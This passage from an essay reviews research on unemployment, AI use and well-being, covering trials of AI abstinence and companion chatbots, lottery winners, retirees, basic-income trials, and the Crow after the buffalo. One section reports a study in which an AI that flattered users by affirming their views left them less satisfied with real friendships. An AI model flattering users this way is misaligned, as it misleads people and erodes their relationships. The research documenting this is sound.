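Autor, Dorn and Hanson also found more premature deaths among young men in the areas exposed to imports. In 2015 the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton had already reported that the death rate of white, non-Hispanic Americans aged 45 to 54 had been rising since the late 1990s, while it kept falling in other rich countries. Suicide, drug overdoses and alcoholic liver disease accounted for much of the rise, which was steepest among people with little education. Case and Deaton later called deaths from these causes "deaths of despair". They blamed a long decline in good jobs for people without a degree, which had lowered wages and then weakened marriage, churchgoing and community life.

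The main criticism is that the drugs themselves explain more than despair does. Christopher Ruhm compared American counties from 1999 to 2015 and found that drug deaths rose faster where the local economy did worse. But he calculated that economic change explained less than a tenth of the national increase, and pointed instead to the supply of cheaper and stronger opioids. The timing supports him, since the deaths followed the spread of prescription painkillers, then heroin, then fentanyl. Case and Deaton accept that the drug companies made the problem much worse, but argue that the pills did most harm where people were already in distress.

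Job loss can have a large effect in one place and still explain little of a national trend. Atheendar Venkataramani and colleagues found that five years after a car assembly plant closed, opioid deaths in the surrounding counties were about 85 per cent higher than expected from similar counties whose plants stayed open. But few counties ever had such a plant. The Danish plant closures also raised death rates, though Denmark had no American-style opioid epidemic, so job loss can shorten lives even without one. The number of deaths probably depends a great deal on which drugs are sold nearby.

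### Whether unemployed people lose their friends

Although losing a job can break up a marriage, people who become unemployed generally don't drift away from their friends. In a 2003 study, the sociologists Duncan Gallie, Serge Paugam and Sheila Jacobs used surveys that followed the same households in several European countries, and found little sign that unemployment reduced people's contact with friends and relatives. How sociable people were depended more on the country they lived in than on whether they had a job.

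Lars Kunze and Nicolai Suppa found that Germans whose workplaces had closed withdrew somewhat, mainly from public activities such as cultural events. They traced this partly to lack of money and partly to social norms. Someone who goes to a concert has to pay for a ticket and may meet acquaintances who ask about work.

Chan and colleagues report that unemployed people can become happier when they reach retirement age, even if neither their income nor their routine changes. This suggests that some of their unhappiness came from stigma, which eases once people no longer expect them to work. To the extent that people withdraw from others because of poverty or shame, a secure income and less social pressure to work should bring many of them back.

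That would not restore the company of colleagues, which the women of Marienthal missed even though they had families and neighbours. A person who stops working can see old friends as often as before and still lose the only place where they regularly met people they had not chosen to spend time with.

### The argument from mutual need

People often grow close by being useful to each other. A man who borrows his neighbour's ladder has a reason to talk to her, and she can later ask him to feed her cat. According to the argument from mutual need, friendships, marriages and neighbourhoods depend on such exchanges more than people notice. Asking for help takes some trust because it means admitting that you can't manage alone, and helping takes time, which shows that the giver cares. A machine that is available at any hour and needs nothing in return removes the reason to ask another person. People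 then have fewer occasions to meet and fewer favours to return, and they may drift apart without meaning to.

One objection is that machines also save time, which people could spend with friends. Another is that people become friends because they like each other. Wealthy people have friends too, and dependence can keep someone in a relationship they would do better to leave. The argument is consistent with all this, since it requires only that need gives people a reason to start talking and keep talking.

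Office workers expect to behave as the argument predicts. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, asked 248 knowledge workers to imagine doing tasks with or without AI and rate how likely they would be to seek a colleague's help. On a five-point scale, the ratings were 0.24 points lower when AI had helped with the task. The drop was largest for brainstorming, at 0.41 points, and too small to distinguish from chance for looking up facts or seeking reassurance. One participant still valued colleagues' help but expected to "need it less".

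Participants were more willing to ask when they imagined using AI in a shared workspace, where colleagues could see what they had already tried. But they were saying what they would do in invented situations. Chow and colleagues also cite research in which people who used AI at work felt a greater need for company and gave their colleagues more help.

### Two weeks without AI

Observing real behaviour gives better evidence. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical purposes. They randomly assigned some to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

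Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the group that gave up AI for two weeks than in the comparison group. This is a small effect, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The group that gave up AI also reported more contact in person and more support from others. They worked about as many hours as before, so they did not make time for the extra company by working less. People socialised more without AI, which suggests that they had not been spending the time it saved them with friends. The difference in loneliness remained among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey two weeks later.

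Participants' comments show that needing help explained part of this, but perhaps not much. About 8 per cent of comments from the two-week group described asking other people for things they would otherwise have asked an AI for, such as a recipe from a relative. In 19 per cent, participants described seeking out more interaction in general, and 9 per cent mentioned more free time or fewer distractions. About 42 per cent reported little or no change in their social lives.

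The trial has weaknesses that could exaggerate the effect. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who have just given up a technology may expect to become more sociable. In the two-week group, 86 per cent completed the final survey, compared with 74 per cent of the others, although the result remained after Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this. They admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which left out those who depend on it most. Mood and general well-being did not improve. The trial is still the best evidence for the argument from mutual need, and its participants mostly wanted help with tasks rather than friendship.

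### Company from a machine

AI companions are chatbots that people use for conversation, comfort or romance, and they include general assistants as well as specialised apps. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with a representative sample of British adults. Before the trial, a third of the participants said they had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year. Most of those had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

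Talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes a week-long experiment in which participants' loneliness scores were about a fifth lower after they talked to a chatbot than before. Loneliness also declined gradually over the week among participants who had no chatbot, perhaps because the daily check-ins made them feel that someone cared. A before-and-after comparison is also weak evidence of how a person will feel the next morning.

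Trials that measured loneliness over several weeks have mostly found no lasting benefit from companion chatbots. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to three weeks of either chatting daily with a companion or playing word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people, and a month later the word games had proved more habit-forming.

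In a trial at the University of British Columbia, 296 first-term students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive bot called Sam or writing one sentence a day in a journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted each other became less lonely. Sam improved students' mood compared with journaling but did no more to reduce loneliness, which fell by about 2 per cent among the bot's users, according to 404 Media.

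Sam expressed more empathy than the students did, so a lack of expressed empathy cannot explain the result. Students were more likely to respond with care when they were texting a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that people feel they matter when they can give support as well as receive it, and that a chatbot gives them no chance to do so. This extends the argument from mutual need, because people may need to be needed as much as they need help. The trial did not test Li's explanation separately. A fellow student also offers the prospect of friendship, which may be enough on its own to make someone feel less lonely.

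Making the chatbot warmer does not seem to solve the problem. Kirk and colleagues adjusted the internal workings of a language model to vary how much it behaved as if seeking a relationship with the user, then had 2,028 people each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The friendlier versions were initially 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but this lead shrank to 4 points. Users of the friendlier versions felt sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their social and emotional health was no better than that of the colder versions' users.

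Many people cite a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI as evidence of harm from chatbots. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. On average, participants became very slightly less lonely and saw slightly less of other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot for comparison, so the season could explain both changes. At equal amounts of use, both voices left people a little less lonely than text did, and personal conversations left them a little lonelier than conversations on topics they chose themselves.

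In the trial's most noticed finding, people who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after accounting for how they had started. But Fang and colleagues did not assign the amount of use, so some people may have talked to ChatGPT more because their month was going badly. The average participant spent only about five minutes a day with the chatbot, so the trial cannot show what happens to people who talk to a companion all evening.

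Longer use also goes with worse outcomes, although the evidence is again correlational. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the follow-up, those who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being. The researchers measured chatbot use and time with people in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell whether companions crowd out friends or people turn to a chatbot after their friends have moved away.

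AI companions might also change what people expect of each other. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied 1,364 people over three weeks. Some used no AI, and the rest discussed personal problems with an AI that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. Those with the affirming AI rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They spent no less time with other people, but they felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, which seemed to explain much of their lower satisfaction. Of 500 other people who tried all three styles, 55 per cent chose the affirming one.

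The participants kept seeing their friends but enjoyed it a little less, so mutual need does not explain the result. It is closer to what happens when someone gets used to good restaurants and finds home cooking dull. Three weeks is too short to show whether the effect would grow or wear off. Diyi Yang, a computer scientist at Stanford, co-wrote this study, the Character.AI survey and the trial of giving up ChatGPT, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three unconnected teams.

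Nearly all these studies recruited people who could find human company if they looked for it. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the Canadian trial, thinks AI companions could be more valuable to isolated people, such as the elderly. A pilot in Australian aged care is consistent with this. UNSW's *Why AI companionship may be part of the future of aged care* (2026) reports that residents' loneliness fell by 16 per cent over five weeks with an AI companion. One resident called the companion a "really, really lovely person". UNSW describes the pilot as small and not definitive.

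## People who have an income without needing a job

Lottery winners, retirees, Gulf citizens in undemanding government posts and people on a guaranteed income give a better idea than Marienthal's impoverished villagers of what happens when people have enough to live on without needing a job. Chan and colleagues reviewed the evidence on the first three groups and concluded that people can live well without ordinary jobs, though many don't. They argue that much depends on whether people chose to stop working and whether those around them think they ought to work.

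### Lottery winners

Chance decides which lottery players win, so what winners do afterwards is fairly clean evidence of how money affects the wish to work. In the American and Swedish studies that Chan and colleagues reviewed, between 85 and 89 per cent of winners kept working. Arvey, Harpaz and Liao found in *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners* that winners who said work was more important in their lives were more likely to keep working, while those who had won more were less likely to.

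Many of those who continued changed how they worked. The Christian Science Monitor's *Powerball numbers* reports that 63 per cent of the 185 Iowa and Ohio winners in that study were still working full time for the same company. The others who kept working must have changed their hours or their employer. Some Swedish winners took unpaid leave for a few weeks at a time, and others cut their hours. Over a lifetime, Swedish winners gave up earnings equal to about 11 per cent of their prize by working less.

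The result is less impressive than it first looks, because most of the winners received much less than the average prize. The Iowa and Ohio winners received $3.39 million on average, but For Work / Against Work, an online collection of writing about employment, gives a standard deviation of $5.08 million, which means that a few enormous prizes raised the average. A 35-year-old who won $300,000 would still need a job. In the sociologist Roy Kaplan's earlier survey of 576 American winners, 11 per cent stopped working, but about a quarter of those who had won a million dollars or more did.

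Even so, three-quarters of Kaplan's millionaires kept working. They already had familiar jobs and colleagues, and they could keep both the prize and the salary. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini found that large prizes still made Swedish winners more satisfied with their lives over a decade later. These winners had a secure income and, in most cases, a job, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of how satisfying life would be with only the income.

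### Chosen and forced retirement

Retirees have actually stopped working, and more than 90 per cent of those in America say they are satisfied with their lives, a figure that has been stable for decades. Chan and colleagues describe a study that followed people into retirement. About 70 per cent felt much the same afterwards, about 25 per cent felt worse for a time and then recovered, and about 5 per cent, often people leaving unpleasant jobs, felt better. The study found no group that felt worse permanently, but it included only people who lived at least eight years into retirement.

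Between 20 and 30 per cent of retirees say they had no real choice about retiring, because of illness, redundancy or a relative who needed care. In several countries they report worse mental and physical health than people who retired willingly, and the difference remains after researchers adjust for health, income and the kind of job. These adjustments are imperfect, because survey questions about health capture only part of how ill someone is. A man who retires because his heart is failing may be unhappy about his illness as well as his lack of choice, and the adjustments won't fully separate the two.

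Mothers provide a second test, in which illness matters less. In one American study, the best predictor of a mother's well-being was whether her situation matched her wishes. Mothers at home who wanted a job fared worse than any other group, including mothers who had a job only because they needed the money. If choice matters this much, a government that pays everyone enough to live on could still leave many people unhappy, because automation would have removed their choice of whether to work.

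Stopping work may also worsen memory. Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared people in their early sixties in the United States, England and eleven other European countries. Interviewers read out ten words and asked people to repeat as many as they could, immediately and again a few minutes later. People remembered fewer words in countries where the pension rules encouraged early retirement. Because people's memory doesn't determine their country's pension rules, Rohwedder and Willis concluded that retirement itself had caused much of the difference.

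Paul Bingley and Alessandro Martinello objected that older people in the early-retiring countries had also spent fewer years at school. Allowing for this made the effect smaller but did not remove it. Later research within the United States and Britain also found a decline. However, Norma Coe and colleagues, who used early-retirement offers from American employers, found no harm to white-collar workers and a possible benefit to manual workers. Retirement probably weakens some people's memory, and how much may depend on how demanding their job was and what they do instead.

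### How much activity a retired person needs

Volunteering can replace part of what a job gave. Chan and colleagues report that older people benefit from volunteering for as little as one hour a week, with little further gain beyond two. The benefits are larger for people who do a variety of tasks and feel appreciated. If an hour or two is enough, a society without jobs would not have to find everyone forty hours of useful activity a week.

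The evidence for such a low threshold is mostly correlational. Eric Kim and colleagues followed nearly 13,000 Americans over 50 and found that, after adjusting for earlier health, those who volunteered at least 100 hours a year were 44 per cent less likely to die over the next four years than those who did not volunteer. But the volunteers did not develop noticeably less heart disease, cancer or diabetes, and it is hard to see how two hours of volunteering a week could prevent so many deaths without preventing the diseases that cause them. Some of the volunteers were probably healthier in ways the survey missed.

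Their sense of purpose also increased, which is easier to believe. The link between caring for others and well-being is less simple. Grandparents who babysit now and then tend to have better mental health, while those who bring up their grandchildren are under more strain. This strain is greater for grandfathers than for grandmothers, in both China and America.

### Light government jobs in the Gulf

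The Gulf monarchies instead gave their citizens jobs that the economy did not strictly need. In 2001 most of them employed over 60 per cent of working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed about 90 per cent. Foreigners did most of the other work. Across Arab countries, public employees report being happier and more satisfied than private-sector employees, and young people in the Gulf have often preferred to stay unemployed until they could get a government job.

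These public jobs paid more than private ones and were much more secure, which could explain the difference in well-being. The difference therefore doesn't establish that a job can support people's well-being even if it involves little work. Public employees could also see that they had a better deal than private employees, a comparison that people in an automated economy would not have.

The arrangement depended on oil. After the price fell in 2014, governments cut subsidies and tried to move citizens into private firms, but many were unwilling to accept the wages. Some citizens protested, and the authorities often responded with repression. Chan and colleagues warn that any population that relies on the state for its living may have little bargaining power when the state changes the terms. This evidence, too, is about dependence on one source of income, and people living on a cash payment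 would have that in common with people in government posts.

### Unemployed Germans who reach retirement age

Retirees are far more satisfied than unemployed people, even though both can spend their days in much the same way. Part of the difference may come from the social norm to work, which applies to people at 58 but not at 65. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011) tested this explanation in *Changing Identity* by following unemployed people into retirement.

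The study is based on a theory by the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, who divide a person's well-being into two parts. One comes from goods, services and free time. The other, identity, comes from meeting society's expectations of people in one's social category. Unemployed people of working age don't meet the expectation that they have a job. When they retire, they move into a category without that expectation, although they still have no job. If identity matters, their satisfaction should rise. The satisfaction of people who retire from a job should stay about the same, because they met society's expectations both before and after retiring.

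Hetschko and colleagues used a German survey that interviewed the same people every year from 1984 to 2009. They compared 696 people who had been unemployed for at least two years before retiring with 2,108 who had retired from jobs. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average life satisfaction of the unemployed rose from 6.12 to 6.47 when they retired, while that of the employed barely changed, from 7.17 to 7.16. The incomes of the unemployed rose by about 6 per cent, but the rise in satisfaction remained after the researchers adjusted for income, health and changes at home. In a summary for the economics website VoxEU, they noted that getting married raises satisfaction by only about 0.2 points.

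The gain was concentrated among men. After the adjustments, men retiring from unemployment gained 0.41 points more than men retiring from jobs, while women in their first long spell of unemployment gained almost nothing. This difference would be expected if German society at the time put more pressure on men to have a job. In Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb's 2014 version of *Changing Identity*, which used slightly different samples, the gain was even larger for people who retired because of outside circumstances. This makes it unlikely that people simply retired when they were already feeling better.

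Other evidence also suggests that being out of work affects how people judge their lives more than how they feel from day to day. Andreas Knabe and colleagues found that long-term unemployed Germans were in about as good a mood over the course of a day as people with jobs, but were much less satisfied with their lives as a whole. They felt sadder than employed people during the same activities, but spent more of the day on activities people enjoy.

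A rival explanation, consistent with Fryer's view, is that retirement brings security as well as respectability. A pension lasts for life and can't be withdrawn because a retiree fails to apply for jobs, so retirees may feel more secure even if their monthly income hardly changes. Hetschko and colleagues adjusted for whether people had been looking for work, which removes some of the relief of no longer having to, but they did not measure how secure people felt. Their result is strong evidence that unemployment hurts for reasons other than low income and empty days, but weaker evidence that the norm is the only other reason.

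### Unemployment where others are out of work too

If people suffer because they fall short of a norm, they should suffer less where more of their neighbours fall short of it too. *Unemployment As A Social Norm* (Clark, 2001) tested this with the first seven years of a British survey that followed the same households. It measured well-being with twelve questions about things like sleep, worry and confidence. Unemployed people had higher well-being when more people in their region were out of work, and also when their partner or other adults in their household were. The pattern was far stronger for men. Employed people often felt worse when others lost their jobs, probably because they feared losing their own.

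An unemployed person will never meet most of the millions of people in a British region, so Howley and Knight (2016), in *The externality cost of neighbour's at work*, used 32,482 English neighbourhoods of about 1,500 residents each. On a 36-point scale of mental well-being, unemployed people scored 1.9 points lower than people in full-time jobs. The gap was much smaller in neighbourhoods where many people were out of work, and also smaller among people who saw themselves as similar to their neighbours. The neighbourhood figures included people kept out of work by illness or caring duties, so they measured joblessness more broadly than Clark's did.

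Oesch and Lipps, in *Does Unemployment Hurt Less if There is More of it Around?*, found no such relief when they examined 8,310 moves from work into unemployment in Germany and 330 in Switzerland. Losing a job lowered satisfaction as much where regional unemployment was high as where it was low. Unemployment hurt no less in the second year than in the first, and people who had been unemployed before did not find it easier the next time.

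High unemployment makes being out of work more normal for a jobless person, but it also makes a new job harder to find. Clark, Knabe and Rätzel (2008), in *Boon or Bane?*, tried to separate these two effects by asking who suffers most. In their German data, high regional unemployment did the most harm to people with good job prospects, whether or not they had a job. It did less harm to unemployed people with little hope of finding work, and sometimes helped them. This may explain part of the disagreement, since a regional average combines both groups.

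Alois Stutzer and Rafael Lalive avoided the problem in a Swiss study by measuring the norm separately from the number of jobs. They used a community's vote for cutting unemployment benefits in a referendum as a measure of how strongly it expected people to work. Unemployed people were less satisfied in communities where more people voted for the cut. Those communities may differ in other ways, such as how conservative they are, but the result is consistent with the British ones. The norm also seems to be stronger among Protestants.

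### If nearly everyone stopped working

The studies give some reason to expect that one part of the harm of joblessness, the shame, would fade as more people lost their jobs. A person who never expected to find a job, and whose neighbours had none either, would be like the Germans who were hurt least by other people's unemployment. Retirement shows that a society can excuse millions of healthy people from work without despising them.

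But German regional unemployment in these studies never went much above 22 per cent, so even in the worst-hit places most adults who wanted a job had one. Nobody can safely extend a trend from that range to a world where 90 per cent have no job. Retirees may also escape blame because people think they have earned their rest over forty years of work, and nobody would think that of a 25-year-old. The norm could take a generation to weaken, and Clark's findings suggest that people who still had jobs would feel less secure in the meantime.

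Some of the harm of losing a job has nothing to do with shame. Chan and colleagues note that the Danish plant closures raised death rates more where local unemployment was high, so having jobless neighbours did not protect people's health. Most families in Marienthal became resigned even though their neighbours were also out of work. A guaranteed income would at least have removed their poverty.

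### Trials of a guaranteed income

The best-known American trial was run by the non-profit OpenResearch in Texas and Illinois from 2020 to 2023. It included 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low incomes. A thousand of them, chosen at random, received $1,000 a month for three years, which raised their household incomes by about 40 per cent. The rest received $50 a month. In 2024 Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues reported that the share of people working was 2 percentage points lower in the group that got the larger payment. People in that group worked about 1.3 hours a week less on average, and their partners cut their hours by a similar amount.

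The recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. They did not find better jobs, and only the younger ones showed signs of studying more. They gave more money to friends and relatives. Their stress and mental distress fell in the first year, but by the second were no lower than in the comparison group. These results are mixed for the worry about automation, because people with more money did not stop working or become idle, but they also did not take up the new projects that some advocates had hoped for.

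A smaller German trial, reported in 2025, had more encouraging results. It paid €1,200 a month for three years to 122 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone. Like the comparison group, they kept working about 40 hours a week, but they were more satisfied with their lives, slept more, had better mental health and saw more of other people. With so few recipients, the trial could easily have missed a cut in hours as small as the American one. The Germans also started out better off, which may be why the money helped them spend more time with friends, rather than easing the pressure of bills for a year as it did in the American trial.

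Finland's trial gives more evidence about people without jobs. In 2017 and 2018 the government paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, about as much as their basic benefit, and let them keep it if they found work. They worked about six days more over a year than other unemployed people. They also rated their lives at 7.3 out of 10, while the comparison group gave a rating of 6.8. Only 31 per cent of recipients and 20 per cent of the others answered the survey, so this comparison is unreliable. If the difference is real, though, it supports the rival explanation of the German retirement study. The recipients were still unemployed and of working age, so the norm still applied to them, but they had a payment that nobody could withdraw. Their gain was about as large as the gain from retiring.

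From 2022, Ireland paid €325 a week to 2,000 artists selected at random from those who qualified. They spent several hours more a week on their art than the artists who were not selected, and they were less often depressed. People seem to benefit more from time without a job when they already know what they want to do with it, as the Irish artists did and many of the Americans perhaps did not.

All these payments had an end date, and a sensible person does not give up a career for three years of payments. The recipients also lived among people who worked, so the trials provide very little evidence about a society in which everyone has a permanent income.

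### Whether the money breaks up marriages

The American government ran larger income experiments between 1968 and 1982, and one finding helped turn politicians against a guaranteed income. Nearly 5,000 families in Seattle and Denver took part in a trial that guaranteed some of them a minimum income. In 1977, Michael Hannan, Nancy Tuma and Lyle Groeneveld reported that Black and white married couples who received the guarantee broke up far more often than those who did not. Later estimates put the increase at about 50%. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had championed a guaranteed income, said in 1978 that he had been wrong.

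Hannan and colleagues thought that the guarantee made wives less dependent on their husbands, since each partner could keep receiving payments after a separation. If that were the only cause, the most generous plans should have had the largest effect on separations, but the least generous plans did. They suggested that generous payments also eased the strain on a marriage, which would partly offset the effect of wives' greater independence.

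In 1990 Glen Cain and Douglas Wissoker reanalysed the data and found no effect on divorce. They pointed out that many families had also received job counselling and training subsidies, and that the original analysis had not properly separated the effects of these from the effect of the cash. Hannan and Tuma defended their result in the same journal. The dispute was never resolved, and the analyses involved so many choices about which couples to include and for how long that the experiment is weak evidence for either side.

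Swedish lotteries offer cleaner evidence. Cesarini and colleagues found that women who won were more likely to divorce in the first years after the prize, though not in the long run. Men who won were less likely to divorce and more likely to marry. The effect of money on a marriage seems to depend on who receives it. Paying each adult separately would give an accounts clerk who has lost her job to AI some means to leave her husband. American research on women's earnings suggests that few happy marriages would end as a result, because wives with jobs were more likely to leave than wives without them only if they were dissatisfied with the marriage.

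### What workers say they would do

Researchers can't pay thousands of people a full salary to stop working, but they can ask about it in a survey. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. He asked those with jobs to imagine a guaranteed income that they would receive only if they quit. They would keep their health insurance, pension and paid leave. The offer began at 60 per cent of their current pay and rose in ten-point steps to 120 per cent.

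Just over half would leave their jobs for 80 per cent of their pay or less, and about three-quarters for 100 per cent. A fifth refused even 120 per cent, in effect giving up a sixth of the income on offer to keep their jobs. This share hardly differed between low and high earners, and was only slightly higher in white-collar jobs (21 per cent) than in manual and service jobs (17 per cent).

Jacobs also sorted workers by what they valued most in a job. The last two columns of the table show what people said they would do if they lost their job and received a basic income. They could choose more than one activity.

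| Main motive | Share of workers | Refused 120% of pay | Would volunteer or care for others | Would look for paid work or start a business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, learning or contributing to society | 33% | 23% | 57% | 46% |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 14% | 46% | 39% |
| Belonging and company | 23% | 17% | 51% | 46% |
| Status and recognition | 17% | 17% | 45% | 55% |

Jacobs concludes that most people are attached to their work for reasons other than money, but the way he sorted them exaggerates this somewhat. About a third of the workers in the table gave their top score to two or three motives, and he assigned each of them to whichever of those motives fewer people rated that highly. This usually meant choosing another motive over pay. He also left out 771 people who rated all four motives equally.

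His own model points to a less flattering view of jobs. Let M be a worker's pay, and let W and H be the value of the purpose, company and status the worker has with the job and without it. If α is the value of an extra unit of money, the payment T that would just persuade the worker to leave is

T = M + (W − H) / α.

A worker who gets more of these goods from the job than from life outside it will demand more than full pay to leave, while one who would leave for less must expect to be better off in other ways without the job. By this formula, the three-quarters who would leave for full pay or less do not expect to be worse off overall, apart from the lost pay. They may value their colleagues and sense of purpose, but they value their free time at least as much, or expect to find the same things elsewhere.

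The people who care most about status fit this reading. Among people who accepted an offer, they asked for the least, a median of 60 per cent of their pay, compared with 80 per cent for people who wanted purpose. More than half of them planned to find other paid work or start a business, so they were giving up a particular job rather than giving up work. If AI could do their next job too, they would have no work in which to pursue their ambitions.

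The answers are also hypothetical. In 2013 Gallup found that two-thirds of American workers thought they would keep working after winning $10 million. Actual winners have kept working more often than that, although most of them won far less. People who thought AI was likely to take their job asked for less money to leave it, perhaps because a guarantee looks better to someone who expects to be laid off, or because they already liked the job less. In India 29 per cent of respondents refused every offer, but this was an online sample in which 77 per cent had degrees.

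The offer in the survey also differs from a lottery prize or a basic income, which people can add to their wages. Jacobs's respondents had to choose between the offered income and their wages, so at 100 per cent of pay they would have earned nothing extra by continuing to work. That helps to explain why three-quarters of them said they would quit, while so few lottery winners do. The closest real equivalent is a pension, which usually pays less than the job did. Most people take it when it becomes available and later say they are content, but they do so at an age when others expect them to retire.

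## The Crow after the buffalo, a people who lost their central activity

The retirees, lottery winners and recipients of cash payments all lived among people who went on working. Some philosophers of automation have turned to the Crow, or Apsáalooke, of the northern Plains to imagine a whole society losing the activity it was organised around. Until the late nineteenth century, the Crow followed the buffalo herds across what is now Montana and Wyoming and fought neighbouring peoples for the land the herds crossed.

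Conquest, rather than machines, ended that way of life. Under attack from the Sioux, the Crow allied themselves with the United States, which assigned them a reservation by treaty in 1868 and had moved them onto it by 1884. Hunters killed nearly all the buffalo, and the government banned war between tribes. In the late 1920s the Crow chief Plenty Coups told his life story to a white writer, Frank Linderman, but ended it when the buffalo disappeared. He said that their loss had left his people in a despair from which they never recovered, and that "after this nothing happened."

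### Why nobody could count coup any more

Jonathan Lear (2006), a philosopher and psychoanalyst, asked in *Radical Hope* what Plenty Coups might have meant if that last sentence was true. He looked for something that really had stopped happening, rather than taking the sentence as a description of depression, which is how most readers would understand it.

His answer was the kind of act that gave Crow life its point, above all counting coup. The University of Chicago's *Exhibition upends traditional representations of Native American cultures* describes how a warrior could count coup by touching an enemy without otherwise harming him. Lear was most interested in another form, in which the warrior planted a stick in the ground before the enemy and then had to defend the spot or die there. The Crow's hunting ground moved with the herds, so they had no fixed border. Planting the stick forced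 rivals to recognise one wherever the Crow needed it.

Much of the rest of Crow life was tied to such deeds. The anthropologist Robert Lowie, who visited the Crow in the early twentieth century, reported that girls as well as boys took their names from a famous man's exploits, wives gained honour from their husbands' deeds in battle, and the Sun Dance, a major ceremony, was a prayer for revenge. The philosopher Charles Taylor quotes Lowie in his 2007 review of the book for The New York Review of Books.

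A warrior who plants his stick and is driven off by the enemy has tried to count coup and failed. If a government agent threatens to jail him for trying, he can still defy the agent. But once the tribes are no longer at war, he can plant a stick and stand beside it without counting coup, because there is no enemy to recognise the line it marks. Lear illustrates the difference with a diner who orders a buffalo burger and learns that the last buffalo is dead. The diner has still ordered, but in a future without restaurants, nothing anyone said would count as ordering.

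Lear thought the loss spread to ordinary tasks such as cooking dinner, which no longer served the purpose of feeding people so that they could hunt and fight. A Crow medicine woman, Pretty Shield, said she was "trying to live a life I do not understand".

The chief's remark could have simpler explanations. In Linderman's book, Plenty Coups adds that Linderman knew that part of his life as well as he did, so he may have seen no need to go over it. He was also speaking through a translator, as David Toole notes in an essay on how Lear handled the evidence. Lear said in an interview for the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective* that he did not know what Plenty Coups had meant and had never claimed to. He had tried to work out what the words could mean if they were true.

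Hubert Dreyfus (2009) raised a more damaging objection to the claim itself in *Comments on Jonathan Lear's "Radical Hope"*. He argued that Lear wavered between saying that the old way of life had become impossible and saying that it had become unintelligible. These claims differ because people can still understand an act that they can no longer perform.

The career of Joseph Medicine Crow suggests that the Crow still understood counting coup after a time when it had been impossible. According to the National Park Service's *Joseph Medicine Crow*, a man who wanted to be a chief had to touch the first enemy to fall, take an enemy's weapon, steal a horse from an enemy camp at night and lead a successful war party. As an American soldier in Europe during the Second World War, Medicine Crow knocked a rifle out of a German's hands, led a squad through enemy lines to fetch ammunition and rode off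 with a German unit's horses. According to a Mountain Home Air Force Base profile, the tribe's elders then proclaimed him a war chief. They could still recognise the deeds sixty years after the move to the reservation. Lear could fairly answer that Medicine Crow needed a world war to perform them, and that no people can build its daily life around that.

### The chickadee

When Plenty Coups was about nine, he went into the mountains alone to fast and seek a dream, as Crow boys did. In the dream, buffalo poured out of a hole in the ground and vanished, and spotted cattle took their place. A storm then flattened a forest, leaving one tree, where a chickadee lived. In Crow tradition, this small bird was a powerful sign of things to come. The elders told the tribe the dream meant that white people would take over the country and the tribes that fought them would fall, but that the Crow could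 survive if they watched and listened to others as the chickadee does.

The dream did not describe the life that would follow, but it made possible what Lear calls radical hope, which is hope for something good that people do not yet have the concepts to understand. Courage also had to change, from holding a position in battle to acting with a clear head when nobody could say what a good outcome would look like.

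Plenty Coups persuaded his people to take up farming, told young people to go to university and led delegations to Washington to defend Crow land. Because the Crow looked to dreams to learn about the future, he could present these changes as following Crow tradition. Medicine Crow, the first Crow to earn a master's degree, followed both Plenty Coups's advice about education and the older rules for warriors.

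The Sioux leader Sitting Bull thought it dishonourable to co-operate with the government. Lear declined to choose between him and Plenty Coups, but Taylor thinks Lear's account shows that Plenty Coups had the better grasp of reality, partly because the delegations kept large territories. Even so, the reservation today covers less than a third of the land in the 1868 treaty. Taylor also doubts that such hope can last without faith in something, whether God, history or human resilience. The Crow had a religion that told them where to look for guidance, but many of the people whom automation displaces will not have one.

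### Crow views of the story

When Lear went to the tribal college on the reservation to speak about his book, an elder interrupted within a minute to ask who his people were. Lear said he was Jewish, and the audience spent hours asking how the Jews had survived and never got to the book. The elders told him they wanted practical advice because they did not know whether the Crow would still exist in fifty years.

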